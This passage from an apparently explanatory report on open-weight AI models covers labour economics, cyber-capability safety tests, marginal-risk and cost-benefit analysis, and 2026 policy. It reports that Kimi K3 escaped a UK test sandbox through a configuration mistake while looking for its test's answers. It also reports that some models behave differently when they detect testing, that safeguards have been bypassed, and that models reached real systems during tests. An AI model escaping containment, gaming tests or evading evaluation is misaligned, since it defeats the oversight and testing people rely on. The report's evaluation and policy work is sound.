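| With AI, at the same price | 15 | 90 | $6,000 | $67 |
| Clients need 20% fewer jobs | 12 | 72 | $4,800 | $67 |
| Clients need 50% fewer jobs | 7.5 | 45 | $3,000 | $67 |
| Competition cuts the price to $240 | 15 | 90 | $3,600 | $40 |

A translator who charges by the hour would reach the last row immediately, and clients would get the whole gain.

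Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for freelance services that ChatGPT could replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%, according to the first version of Humlum and Vestergaard's paper. Demand for some other skills rose. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* cites a study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, which found that freelancers in highly exposed occupations lost both work and earnings.

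These studies cover particular online platforms. Translators who lose jobs on one may find other clients or a different kind of work, so their total income could fall less than their income on the platform. The results also depend on how easily clients can do the job themselves with a chatbot. A freelancer whose clients pay for judgement or legal responsibility is better protected than one who sells routine text.

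### What owning a model could change for a worker

The theory of outside options suggests how a worker might gain from an open-weight model. Suppose an employee produces $6,000 a month for an employer and could earn $4,000 as a freelancer. If they split the difference equally, the employee's pay is

½ × (6,000 + 4,000) = $5,000

If a model on the employee's own laptop would raise freelance earnings to $4,400, pay rises to $5,200. If the employee could instead rent an equally useful closed model for $20 a month, freelance earnings would be $4,380 after the fee, and pay would rise to $5,190. Nearly all the benefit comes from having AI, and owning it adds $10 to pay. Ownership would matter more if the supplier later raised its price or withdrew the model.

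Rivals can use the same models. If their competition cut the employee's potential freelance earnings to $3,800, pay would fall to $4,900, less than before AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger model this effect in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (2026), where AI lowers the expertise needed to enter an occupation, more people compete for the work, and wages depend on whether productivity rises faster than scarcity falls. The drop in job moves that Azar and colleagues found suggests that outside options have worsened for American workers exposed to AI, though their data don't distinguish people who own a model from people who rent one.

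A worker could also fine-tune a model and take the adapter to the next job. A claims handler's adapter might be trained on years of corrections that would otherwise stay in the employer's system. But if the examples came from the employer's files, the employer may own them or have a duty to keep them confidential. A freelancer may have a stronger claim to the examples, unless client contracts transfer the rights. Written instructions and general skill with AI are easier to take along, and neither requires owning a model. No published study appears to have tested whether a personal adapter raises pay.

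Privacy from the employer is a more immediate benefit. Prompts to a local model don't have to pass through a company account that administrators can read. The worker would also need a separate computer, because monitoring software on an employer's machine can record the screen. In the survey for the first draft of *Labor as Capital*, 65% of workers believed their employer monitored their computer activity and 26% reported screen recording. Moving work files to a private laptop could also break the worker's contract, even if no AI company received them.

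The $10 experiment showed that some people will give up money to control data about their work, but it didn't test whether that control protects their future pay.

### Bargaining together

In the *Labor as Capital* survey, 70% of workers supported the right to sell their own work data, making it the most popular remedy. In the paper's formal model, this right could leave workers worse off than they would be without AI, because one worker's data can replace another's.

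Suppose an employer wants to train a tool on two claims handlers' records. Either set alone is worth $80 to the employer, and both are worth $100. Once one handler has agreed to sell, the other's records add only $20. If the handlers bargain separately and each splits that $20 equally with the employer, each handler gets $10. If they bargain together, the employer gets no records without a deal, so the whole $100 is at stake. Splitting it equally with the employer gives the handlers $50, or $25 each. If the two sets of records were identical, the handlers would earn nothing by bargaining separately.

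Each sale also makes the employer less dependent on the other handler, which weakens that person's position in the next pay talks. In the model, collective ownership avoids both problems and removes workers' reason to hide what they know. But the model leaves out disagreements within the group. A top performer whose records are worth far more than anyone else's may object to an equal share.

American film actors have an agreement of this kind. In 2023, their union, the Screen Actors Guild, won contract terms that bar studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent. A right to refuse gives actors something to bargain with, though it doesn't guarantee a good price. That right may work better for well-known actors than it would for claims handlers, because studios can't easily substitute one star's face for another's.

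A profit share would avoid having to work out whose knowledge produced the gain. In JPMorganChase's records, owners who used AI regularly kept roughly $16,000 a year of extra revenue. If AI caused all of that, a 10% profit share would give staff $1,600 between them. But staff could get nothing in a bad year, even if AI had saved a lot of time.

Members of a worker cooperative would receive both P and W, as a self-employed translator does. They could share a model and an adapter trained on their combined work, and decide together who may use it. Competition could still pass much of the gain to customers. No study appears to have measured how profit sharing or cooperative ownership changes the division of gains from AI.

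## Safety evaluations: what open release adds to risk

A developer can't take back an open-weight model after releasing it. That lets a small firm rely on it, but also lets a criminal keep using it. Developers and government institutes therefore test what malicious users could do with a model. Most of the recent tests concern cyberattacks.

### What a developer gives up

The supplier of a closed model can monitor requests, block dangerous ones, ban customers and withdraw the model. A developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

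Open release also makes flaws harder to correct. After researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could add a filter for every customer at once. If the weights had been public, anyone who wanted to exploit the flaw could have kept the old version. Developers can build safeguards into the weights, for example by training a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can train these safeguards away.

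The use of the largest open-weight models is a little easier to control because they need more than one server, so many users reach them through a host, which can monitor requests and ban customers. An attacker can still look for a less careful host or rent processors and run the model directly.

Closed models' safeguards fail too. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says sophisticated attackers can bypass safeguards about half the time within ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time. The supplier of a closed model may notice the failed attempts and close the account, but nobody monitors a model running on a private machine. The 2026 edition of the report concludes that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*.

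### Marginal risk

Openly releasing a dangerous model may add little risk if criminals already have something just as good. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) defines marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or existing technologies, such as web search.

Suppose a criminal group attacks 1,000 small firms a year. It would break into 20 of them with ordinary hacking tools, 50 with a closed model it reaches through a stolen account, or 60 with a new open-weight model. If the group could have used the closed model anyway, the release adds 10 break-ins. If it couldn't, the release adds 40.

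Kapoor and colleagues divide the analysis into six steps. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises these steps, and the right-hand column applies them to this kind of attack.

| Step | Break-ins at small firms |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | Criminals use an open-weight model to break into office networks and demand ransoms |
| Assess the risk without the model | They already have hacking tools, older open-weight models and illegal access to closed ones |
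| Assess existing defences | Firms have software updates, antivirus programs and login controls |
| Look for evidence of added risk | Tests show how much further the new model gets than older ones |
| Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against | Firms may or may not install fixes before criminals find the holes |
| State the uncertainties | Test networks differ from real ones, and nobody knows how many criminals would use the model |

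The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) examined recent attacks in which AI agents operated hacking software (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It found that the agents exploited no new kinds of weakness and used tools that a typical attacker could already get. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. AI therefore seems to have added mainly scale. This matters to small firms because criminals may not have bothered with them when each attack took hours of skilled work.

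In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open release added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, and that the evidence on several other kinds of misuse was weak. They expected the risk to change as models and defences improved. Models can now attack a whole simulated network by themselves, so the assessment of cyber risk needs to be revisited with newer evidence.

Marginal risk can also be misleading when releases come in quick succession. If each new open-weight model allowed 10% more break-ins than the one before, every release would look minor, but eight in a row would more than double the number of break-ins. A developer therefore needs to compare its model with a fixed starting point as well as with the latest rival model.

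### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained gpt-oss further to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

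The altered models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" risk level in the company's safety rules. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the state of the art. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

Testing an altered model was the right approach, because testing the standard version would partly have measured safeguards that users could remove. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it sounds. OpenAI could monitor o3's users and withdraw the model, so a somewhat weaker model without those controls could still be more dangerous. The comparison with other open-weight models comes closer to measuring marginal risk.

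All five researchers worked for OpenAI, which had an interest in the outcome. They could also only test the training methods available in 2025. People can apply better methods to the same weights for as long as copies exist, so a worst-case test may become outdated while the model is still in use.

### Government tests in 2026

Government institutes usually test a model after its developer has announced it. In July 2026, AISI reported on two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from those a technically minded beginner could do to those that need an expert. It also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to carry it out.

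GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On the network, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, ran its own tests, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's cyber abilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was also four months older.

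The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work.

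By the end of the year, an open-weight model had reached a much higher level. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares Moonshot's newer model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June only to a small group for defensive work. AISI used three new simulated networks with stronger protection. The table gives the number of complete attacks, based on Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

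| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with basic protections; attacker starts inside | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Similar company with stronger protections; attacker starts outside | 1 of 10 | None |
| Well-secured network with no known way in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The differences between the two models are too small to mean anything. The 12 failures also don't prove that the third network was safe, since a model with a 20% chance of success per attempt would still fail 12 times in a row about 7% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved that network in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

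AISI had switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison. It tested Kimi as released, and Kimi refused no requests. A successful run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, a complete attack would cost an average of $140 on the first network and $420 on the second. By comparison, 20 hours of expert work on the easier "Last Ones" would cost $1,200 at $60 an hour.

Real networks may be harder to attack. The simulated ones had no staff looking for intruders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI had also planted a way into the first two networks. The results therefore apply best to firms where nobody monitors the systems, which probably include many small firms.

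These government tests cover only hacking, so they don't update OpenAI's findings on biology. The 2026 safety report also warns that some models can distinguish tests from real use and behave differently, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A model that shows less capability in a test than in real use would look safer than it is.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

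If users can train away a model's refusals, a developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on unfiltered data and some on data with text related to biological threats removed. The researchers then tried to add the missing knowledge to the filtered models.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards, which developers added after the main training. The filtering didn't measurably harm unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool, so filtering protects less when a model can browse the web.

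Moonshot tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, though it started later in the process. It removed security-related material from the further training but kept general programming tasks (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It then compared the result with a version trained with that material included. Each model got a short hint and the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to take control of the program.

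| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without filtering | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

Further training without filtering would have raised the score by 57.2 points, and filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model still solves more than twice as many of these tasks as Kimi K3. AISI's December results also show how much ability remained after filtering, because they come from the filtered model.

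The filtering probably did less than in *Deep Ignorance* for two reasons. Kimi K3 had already learned from its original training data, and removing material later couldn't take that knowledge away. Hacking also draws on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, whereas much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specialised facts. Filtering the training data from the start for a model of Kimi's size would be a stronger test, but the models in *Deep Ignorance* had only about 1/400 as many weights.

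Even so, the release may have added little marginal risk. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on the same test. But Moonshot wrote and ran the test, and models with similar scores may differ on longer attacks. An unfiltered release would have scored higher than DeepSeek's model, so filtering may have kept Moonshot from raising the level of hacking skill that anyone can download.

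Filtering a model's training data removes very little that most small firms need. A bookkeeping practice has no use for a model that can take over a browser, but a firm that tests other companies' security would lose a useful capability.

### How the lag gives defenders time

Closed models usually reach a new level of hacking ability before open-weight models do. In the meantime, software makers and security teams can use the closed model to find weaknesses while its supplier controls who has access.

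Suppose a software company uses a new closed model to find a hole in its accounting program. The company takes two months to write a fix, and its customers take another three to install it. If open-weight models are seven months behind closed ones, customers have two months to spare. If they are only four months behind, criminals have a month in which they can use an open-weight model to attack firms that haven't installed the fix.

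AISI estimated the lag in hacking at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The December results suggest the lag has held fairly steady since. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro just under five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

The level of danger can jump even when the lag is steady. Closed models made unusually large advances in hacking in the spring of 2026, and those abilities reached open-weight models about as quickly as smaller advances had. According to Faisal, AISI expects the abilities of today's best closed models to reach open-weight models during 2027. Those would include breaking into a network like the one that only the two Astra models solved.

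Controlling closed models' output more strictly could also give defenders more time if Chinese developers have been copying from it, as Anthropic alleges. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has made a similar accusation about Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Defenders are using the time they have to fix flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, which runs most servers, fixed more than a thousand in one month. But a fix protects only the firms that install it. It can also show attackers where the flaw was, so firms that are slow to update may be worse off than before.

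### From test scores to actual attacks

The harm from hacking in a year is roughly

number of attackers × attacks per attacker × success rate × damage per successful attack

Safety tests measure only the success rate of attacks, and only on artificial networks. If a new model raised that rate from 10% to 30% and nothing else changed, harm would triple. Harm would rise much less if criminals already had more stolen data than they could use, and much more if cheap attacks drew in new criminals.

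The evidence on actual attacks is recent and incomplete. In early November 2026, British officials had seen a surge in the flaws that software makers were finding, but no matching rise in attacks that exploited them. On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, with incidents in several sectors. One of the hacking programs involved was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October. Both reports can be true, since criminals may be using AI for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand.

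The NCSC attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of hacking software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". It doesn't say how many attacks used open models and how many used resellers. If most attackers used resold access to closed models, open release would have contributed little to the rise, and stopping the resellers would do more good than restricting open release.

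Better records may not fully settle this. After an attack, the supplier of a closed model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, could search its logs if police gave it the details. An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no such logs. The lack of monitoring therefore makes the harm harder to measure as well as to prevent.

### Inspection and defence

Closed models can cause trouble even when their developers control them. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. Most got in by simple means, such as reusing exposed login details.

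Open weights let outsiders study a model without the developer's permission. Some safety research needs direct access to the weights, and AISI relies on open-weight models for part of its work on how models function. Independent researchers can also check a developer's claims, as AISI did when it tested the filtered version of Kimi, although that test needed only API access.

Open-weight models can help with defence too. Moonshot argues that they let teams check old programs that rarely get a security review. The Decoder also reports that Hugging Face, which hosts model downloads, used open-weight models in July 2026 to help fend off an attack by OpenAI models. A defender may need to examine harmful code that a closed model refuses to handle.

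Open access to AI models can help both attackers and defenders. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to favour attackers in the short term because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough to run unsupervised. An attacker can let an agent fail a hundred times, but a single mistake by a defender's agent could shut down the firm's systems. Many defenders could use closed models, so open weights mainly help them with work that suppliers block or that firms can't send to an outside provider.

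### What a firm must secure itself

A firm that runs its own model takes over security work that a supplier would otherwise do.

| Task | API rental | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|
| Update the software that runs the model | Supplier | Firm |
| Correct faults in the model | Supplier | Firm, once a correction exists |
| Check where the weights came from | Supplier | Firm |
| Control who can use the model | Firm protects its access key; supplier can detect abuse | Firm |
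| Limit what an agent can reach | Mostly the firm | Firm |

Updates cover the operating system, the program that runs the model, and the model itself. Updating the weights won't fix a vulnerability in the server software.

If a firm's model server accepts requests from the open internet, strangers can use the firm's hardware and perhaps reach its documents. The NCSC warns that attackers can now find an unprotected API or forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. Even a small office should give each member of staff a separate login and keep the server on its internal network.

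An organization that uses an open model should download the weights from the developer's own account, since anyone can upload an altered copy under a similar name. Developers often publish a checksum, a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. A matching checksum shows that the copy is genuine, but it can't show that the original is free of hidden faults. Files in some older formats can run a program when opened, so a format that holds only the weights is safer.

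An agent needs tighter limits than a chatbot because it can act on what it reads. In August 2026, Kimi K3 used a configuration mistake to reach the internet from a British test environment that was supposed to isolate it, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). It was looking for the answers to its test, and nobody suffered direct harm. An agent that sorts invoices shouldn't be able to send payments or read staff records, whether the model behind it is open or closed.

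If this work takes two hours a month at $60 an hour, it costs $120, nearly four times the $32 monthly hosting bill used in the cost calculations. A host would also update the server and its software, leaving the firm to protect its own access key and choose what its agents can reach.

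## Weighing the risk against the gains

One way to compare the gains and risks of open release is to express both in money. The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends on who receives the savings and how bad the worst harm could be.

### A break-even risk

Nagle and Yue estimated that buyers could save $24.8 billion a year by switching from closed models to cheaper open-weight ones. Suppose open release also adds a yearly chance, p, of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm equals the savings when

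p × $1,000 billion = $24.8 billion, so p ≈ 2.5%

Open release passes this test if it adds less than 2.5 percentage points to the yearly risk. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, calls a break-even figure like this a "switching value".

But most of the savings probably aren't new wealth. Suppose a firm pays $12 for AI work that costs the closed supplier $3 to run. The firm moves to a host that charges $2, which just covers the host's costs. The firm saves $10, but the supplier loses $9 of profit, and only $1 comes from using less computing. The *Green Book* treats a transfer of money as leaving society as a whole no better or worse off, and the $9 is much like a transfer. If a tenth of the $24.8 billion is a net gain, as in this example, the break-even risk falls to about 0.25% a year, or one such disaster every 400 years instead of every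 40.

The tenth is only an assumption. The true share would be higher if lower prices led many new firms to use AI, because the savings estimate leaves those firms out. It would be lower if the closed suppliers would have spent their lost profit on useful research.

The answer also differs between countries. Athey and Scott Morton treat fees paid to a foreign AI supplier as a loss of national income. A British appraisal counts only effects on UK residents, so it would count the firm's whole $10 saving if the supplier's owners live abroad. An American appraisal would count only $1 if the owners were American. Countries that import AI therefore have a reason to accept more risk from open release than the United States does, even if everyone agrees on the facts.

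The gain and the risk being compared also have to come from the same decision. The $24.8 billion comes from models that people can already download, and blocking the next release wouldn't take those away. If the next release added a tenth to the net gain, or $248 million a year, it would have to add less than 0.025 percentage points to the yearly risk to be worthwhile.

### How much a pound is worth to different people

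A transfer can still matter if the people who gain need the money more than the people who lose it. The *Green Book* allows for this with a distributional weight:

weight = (median income of the population ÷ median income of the group)^1.3

The 1.3 is an estimate of how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. An extra pound is worth about 2.46 times (2^1.3) as much to a group with half the median income as to one at the median, and about 0.41 times as much to a group with twice the median income.

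If £1 moves from shareholders with twice the median income to users with half the median, the weighted gain is £2.46 − £0.41 = £2.05, although the transfer creates no wealth. If the users are software developers who earn 1.5 times the median, the gain is only 18p. The next table applies these weights to the savings. It assumes that a tenth of the savings is net gain in the weighted cases and that people with the median income bear the $1 trillion harm.

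| How to count the savings | Yearly gain | Break-even yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Count all $24.8 billion | $24.8 billion | 2.5% |
| Count only the net gain | $2.5 billion | 0.25% |
| Weighted, with users at half the median income and shareholders at twice | $52 billion | 5.2% |
| Weighted, with users at 1.5 times the median income and shareholders at twice | $5.6 billion | 0.56% |

For now, 0.56% is probably a better guide than 5.2%, because software companies buy so many of the tokens. That could change if small shops and self-employed workers became the main users, or if competition led companies to pass the savings on to poorer customers.

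The weights are also open to dispute. Hammitt (2026) argues in *Judging Social Priority and Marginal Utility of Income* that there is no objective way to compare wellbeing between people, so analysts have to choose weights by judgement. The *Green Book* requires them to show the unweighted result too.

*Why OMB's Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* criticises similar American weights and warns that applying them to property losses could be very inefficient. With the British weights, for example, a rule that cost rich households £5,000 to prevent a £1,000 loss for poor ones would pass. Giving the poor households £1,000 would help them as much for a fifth of the cost. Similarly, if open release is meant to help poorer users, paying part of their AI bills might do so with less risk.

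### Why catastrophes fit the method badly

Nobody can measure p well enough to use the threshold with confidence. If the true risk were 2.5% a year, the chance of ten years without a disaster would be 78%. At 0.25% a year, it would be 98%. A decade without a disaster would therefore be only weak evidence about which figure was right, and powerful open-weight models haven't existed for nearly that long.

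The size of the harm is just as uncertain, and the worst cases can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose a release adds a 0.2% yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster and a 0.02% chance of a $50 trillion one. The smaller disaster adds $2 billion a year to the expected harm, while the larger one adds $10 billion despite being ten times less likely. The *Green Book* warns that standard ranges often miss such rare, extreme outcomes.

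A money total also doesn't show how unequally a harm is spread. If the value of an extra pound falls as income rises at the rate the 1.3 implies, taking 90% of one person's income does about 3.7 times as much damage as taking 0.9% from each of 100 people with the same starting income, though the total loss in pounds is the same. The weighting formula doesn't capture this difference because it gives the same weight to every pound a group loses. The people harmed, such as patients at a hospital that criminals shut down, may also get none of the savings.

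Deaths raise a similar problem, because the *Green Book*'s standard value for preventing a death applies to small changes in risk, such as those from a safer road, and a pandemic would change the risk much more. The guide also says that analysts generally can't put a money value on national security.

The guide's approach to climate change may be a better example to follow. It says nobody can assign probabilities to different amounts of warming, so planners should test long-lived projects against both 2°C and 4°C. A government could likewise test an AI policy against a mild case, in which open models make ordinary crime somewhat easier, and a severe one, in which they help someone cause a disaster. It could then look for a policy that does tolerably well in both.

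### Concentrated control as a risk

Keeping AI closed has its own dangers, which the calculation leaves out. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares advanced AI to oil. A state funded by oil depends less on its citizens' work, so its rulers have less reason to invest in them. If AI does most of the work, powerful companies and governments could likewise lose their reason to invest in ordinary people. The paper proposes using defensive technology to avert disasters without central control, spreading AI that makes people more productive, and bringing institutions closer to the public.

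Open weights can help spread power over AI because no company or government can take back a copy. Konwinski (2026) argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a company controlling access to the best AI can start to see itself as the technology's governor. The essay cites Anthropic, which changed a model's behaviour without telling users and reversed course after researchers criticised it.

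Concentration also makes failures spread. In a World Economic Forum article, Kostanyan cites an estimate that three suppliers handle about 88% of American companies' API use in live products. A fault or policy change at one of them could disrupt thousands of businesses at once, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did in 2024.

Many people on both sides of this debate have money at stake. Kostanyan's employer, Reflection, develops open-weight models. Drago is at Workshop Labs, an AI company, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*. Konwinski co-founded Databricks, which sells tools for building with AI models. The 88% estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. A July 2026 open letter in favour of open weights, with more than 200 signatories, appears on the website of Microsoft, which rents out the computing power to run open-weight models.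 OpenAI and Anthropic would gain if governments restricted free alternatives to their closed models.

Open weights may be a weaker check on power than their supporters hope. *All Watched Over* (2026) points out that AI systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres, unlike computers in the 1970s, which got smaller and spread out. If only a few companies can afford to run the best models at scale, publishing the weights moves some power from model developers to the owners of data centres.

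A disaster could also lead governments to take much tighter control of AI, as Drago and Laine themselves warn. A reckless release might therefore cause the concentration it was meant to prevent. Their argument supports building defences alongside open release, and it is a better case for keeping good models widely available than for publishing every new capability immediately.

A check on power is hard to value in dollars, but a switching value shows the least a supporter of open release must believe it is worth. If open release brings a net gain of $2.5 billion and an expected harm of $5 billion a year, the check on power would have to be worth at least $2.5 billion a year to justify it.

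### Thresholds and case-by-case judgement

Some people would let developers publish most models but not those above a danger threshold, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network unaided. Their best argument is that a government can later relax a threshold that proves too strict, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is published. Most small firms would also lose little under a threshold at first, though they would lose more over time if useful and dangerous abilities kept improving together, as they have in programming and hacking.

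A threshold's main weakness is that it binds only developers within a government's reach. If a Chinese developer publishes an equally capable model, criminals can use that instead, so an American ban would do little to stop them while depriving users of a domestic option.

The alternative is to judge the marginal risk of each release. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, recommended against restricting open weights at that time. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future, and proposed that the government collect evidence and act if the risks grew. That was a reasonable response to the models of 2024, which couldn't attack a whole simulated network by themselves.

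Case-by-case judgement avoids blocking a model that adds nothing to what criminals already have. But evidence of real harm arrives only after release, when the weights cannot be withdrawn. The two camps therefore disagree most when the tests are inconclusive. Supporters of a threshold would hold the model back, while supporters of case-by-case judgement would usually publish it. They could narrow the gap by agreeing before testing which results would stop a release. The joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 took place before Moonshot published the weights, so testing before release is feasible if developers cooperate.

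### Policies between full release and a ban

Governments and developers can keep some of the gains without accepting all of the risk.

| Policy | Gains that users keep | Risk that it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Delay release by six months | Everything after the delay | Attacks on flaws that defenders fix in the meantime |
| Filter dangerous material from training data | Nearly everything most firms need | Probably more in biology than in hacking |
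| License several hosts and make fine-tuning portable | Choice of host and control of tuned adapters, but no local copy | Most unmonitored misuse, unless someone steals the weights |
| Regulate closed suppliers' fees and switching terms | Lower fees and an easier exit | None, but it adds none |
| Provide public computing | Lower computing bills | None |

A delay costs less than a ban. If a release would bring a net gain of $248 million a year, waiting six months costs $124 million, while a ban would give up the $248 million every year. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than about one in 8,000. But it achieves little if software makers don't use the time to fix flaws, or if a rival publishes a similar model anyway.

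Filtering costs ordinary users least, and a developer can combine it with a delay.

Licensed hosting would suit firms that care more about price than about holding a copy. The developer would let several companies run the model without publishing its weights, and a bookkeeping practice could move its adapter from one host to another. The hosts could monitor use, and the developer could withdraw a dangerous version. The practice could switch hosts if one raised its prices, but it would have no such protection if the developer raised the fee it charges every host. Each extra host also gives thieves another place to steal the weights from.

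Regulating fees would directly limit the supplier's margin. Athey and Scott Morton find that a government can raise national welfare by regulating both usage and access fees, alongside policies that help displaced workers find productive work elsewhere. They suggest spending more on services such as healthcare and education, and helping workers move into those jobs. The regulator would need to know suppliers' costs, and a cap set too low could discourage suppliers from improving their models.

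Rules that make it easier to switch suppliers would be less demanding for a regulator. They could require suppliers to give longer notice before retiring a model and to let customers export their examples, instructions and agents' stored memory. These rules would make customers less dependent on a closed supplier without giving criminals anything new, so they look like the safest place to start. However, customers still couldn't keep using a model after the supplier withdrew it.

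Public computing would probably do less for small firms, because hosting an open-weight model is already cheap. A practice that pays a host $32 a month can save at most $32 a month. Public money might achieve more by training models, as the Swiss consortium has done. But a government that published a very capable model would face the same safety questions as a company.

### The law in December 2026

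The main American scheme for testing advanced models before release is voluntary. It follows an executive order of 2 June 2026, and the White House finalised it in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about it, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

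The White House's AI vetting scheme initially left out open-weight models, according to three unnamed people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). About a week later, WIRED reported that officials expected to change this. According to PYMNTS's summary of the WIRED report, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), open models could join the scheme once they reached the level of the most advanced models. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), gives the standard as Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

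Officials had reasons for and against the change. If only closed models could get government approval, companies might avoid open ones even when they were cheaper. But tests lasting up to 30 days could slow development. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't check whether the change has taken effect.

Keeping the AI review framework secret may favour large companies, because a small developer can't easily prepare for tests it hasn't seen. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview it gave the industry.

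The scheme also doesn't cover the models that matter most here. It applies to American developers, but the open-weight model that matched Mythos 5 in British hacking tests came from Moonshot in China.

The United States hasn't banned Chinese open-weight models. There had been talk of putting their developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations, but the government hadn't done so as of mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou describes a narrower response that includes bans on government purchases, support for American open models and technical barriers to distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Anthropic, for instance, now stops users from editing a conversation's history in ways that could help them extract Claude's reasoning.

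The government's support for open models has limits. Its August technology strategy names 15 critical areas and lists 12 subfields under AI but doesn't mention open weights, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026). The strategy does say its lists are incomplete.

In November, the administration also restricted remote access to advanced American chips, aiming at China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). That could slow the training of future Chinese models, but it doesn't stop an American firm from running one it has already downloaded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right points in the chain.

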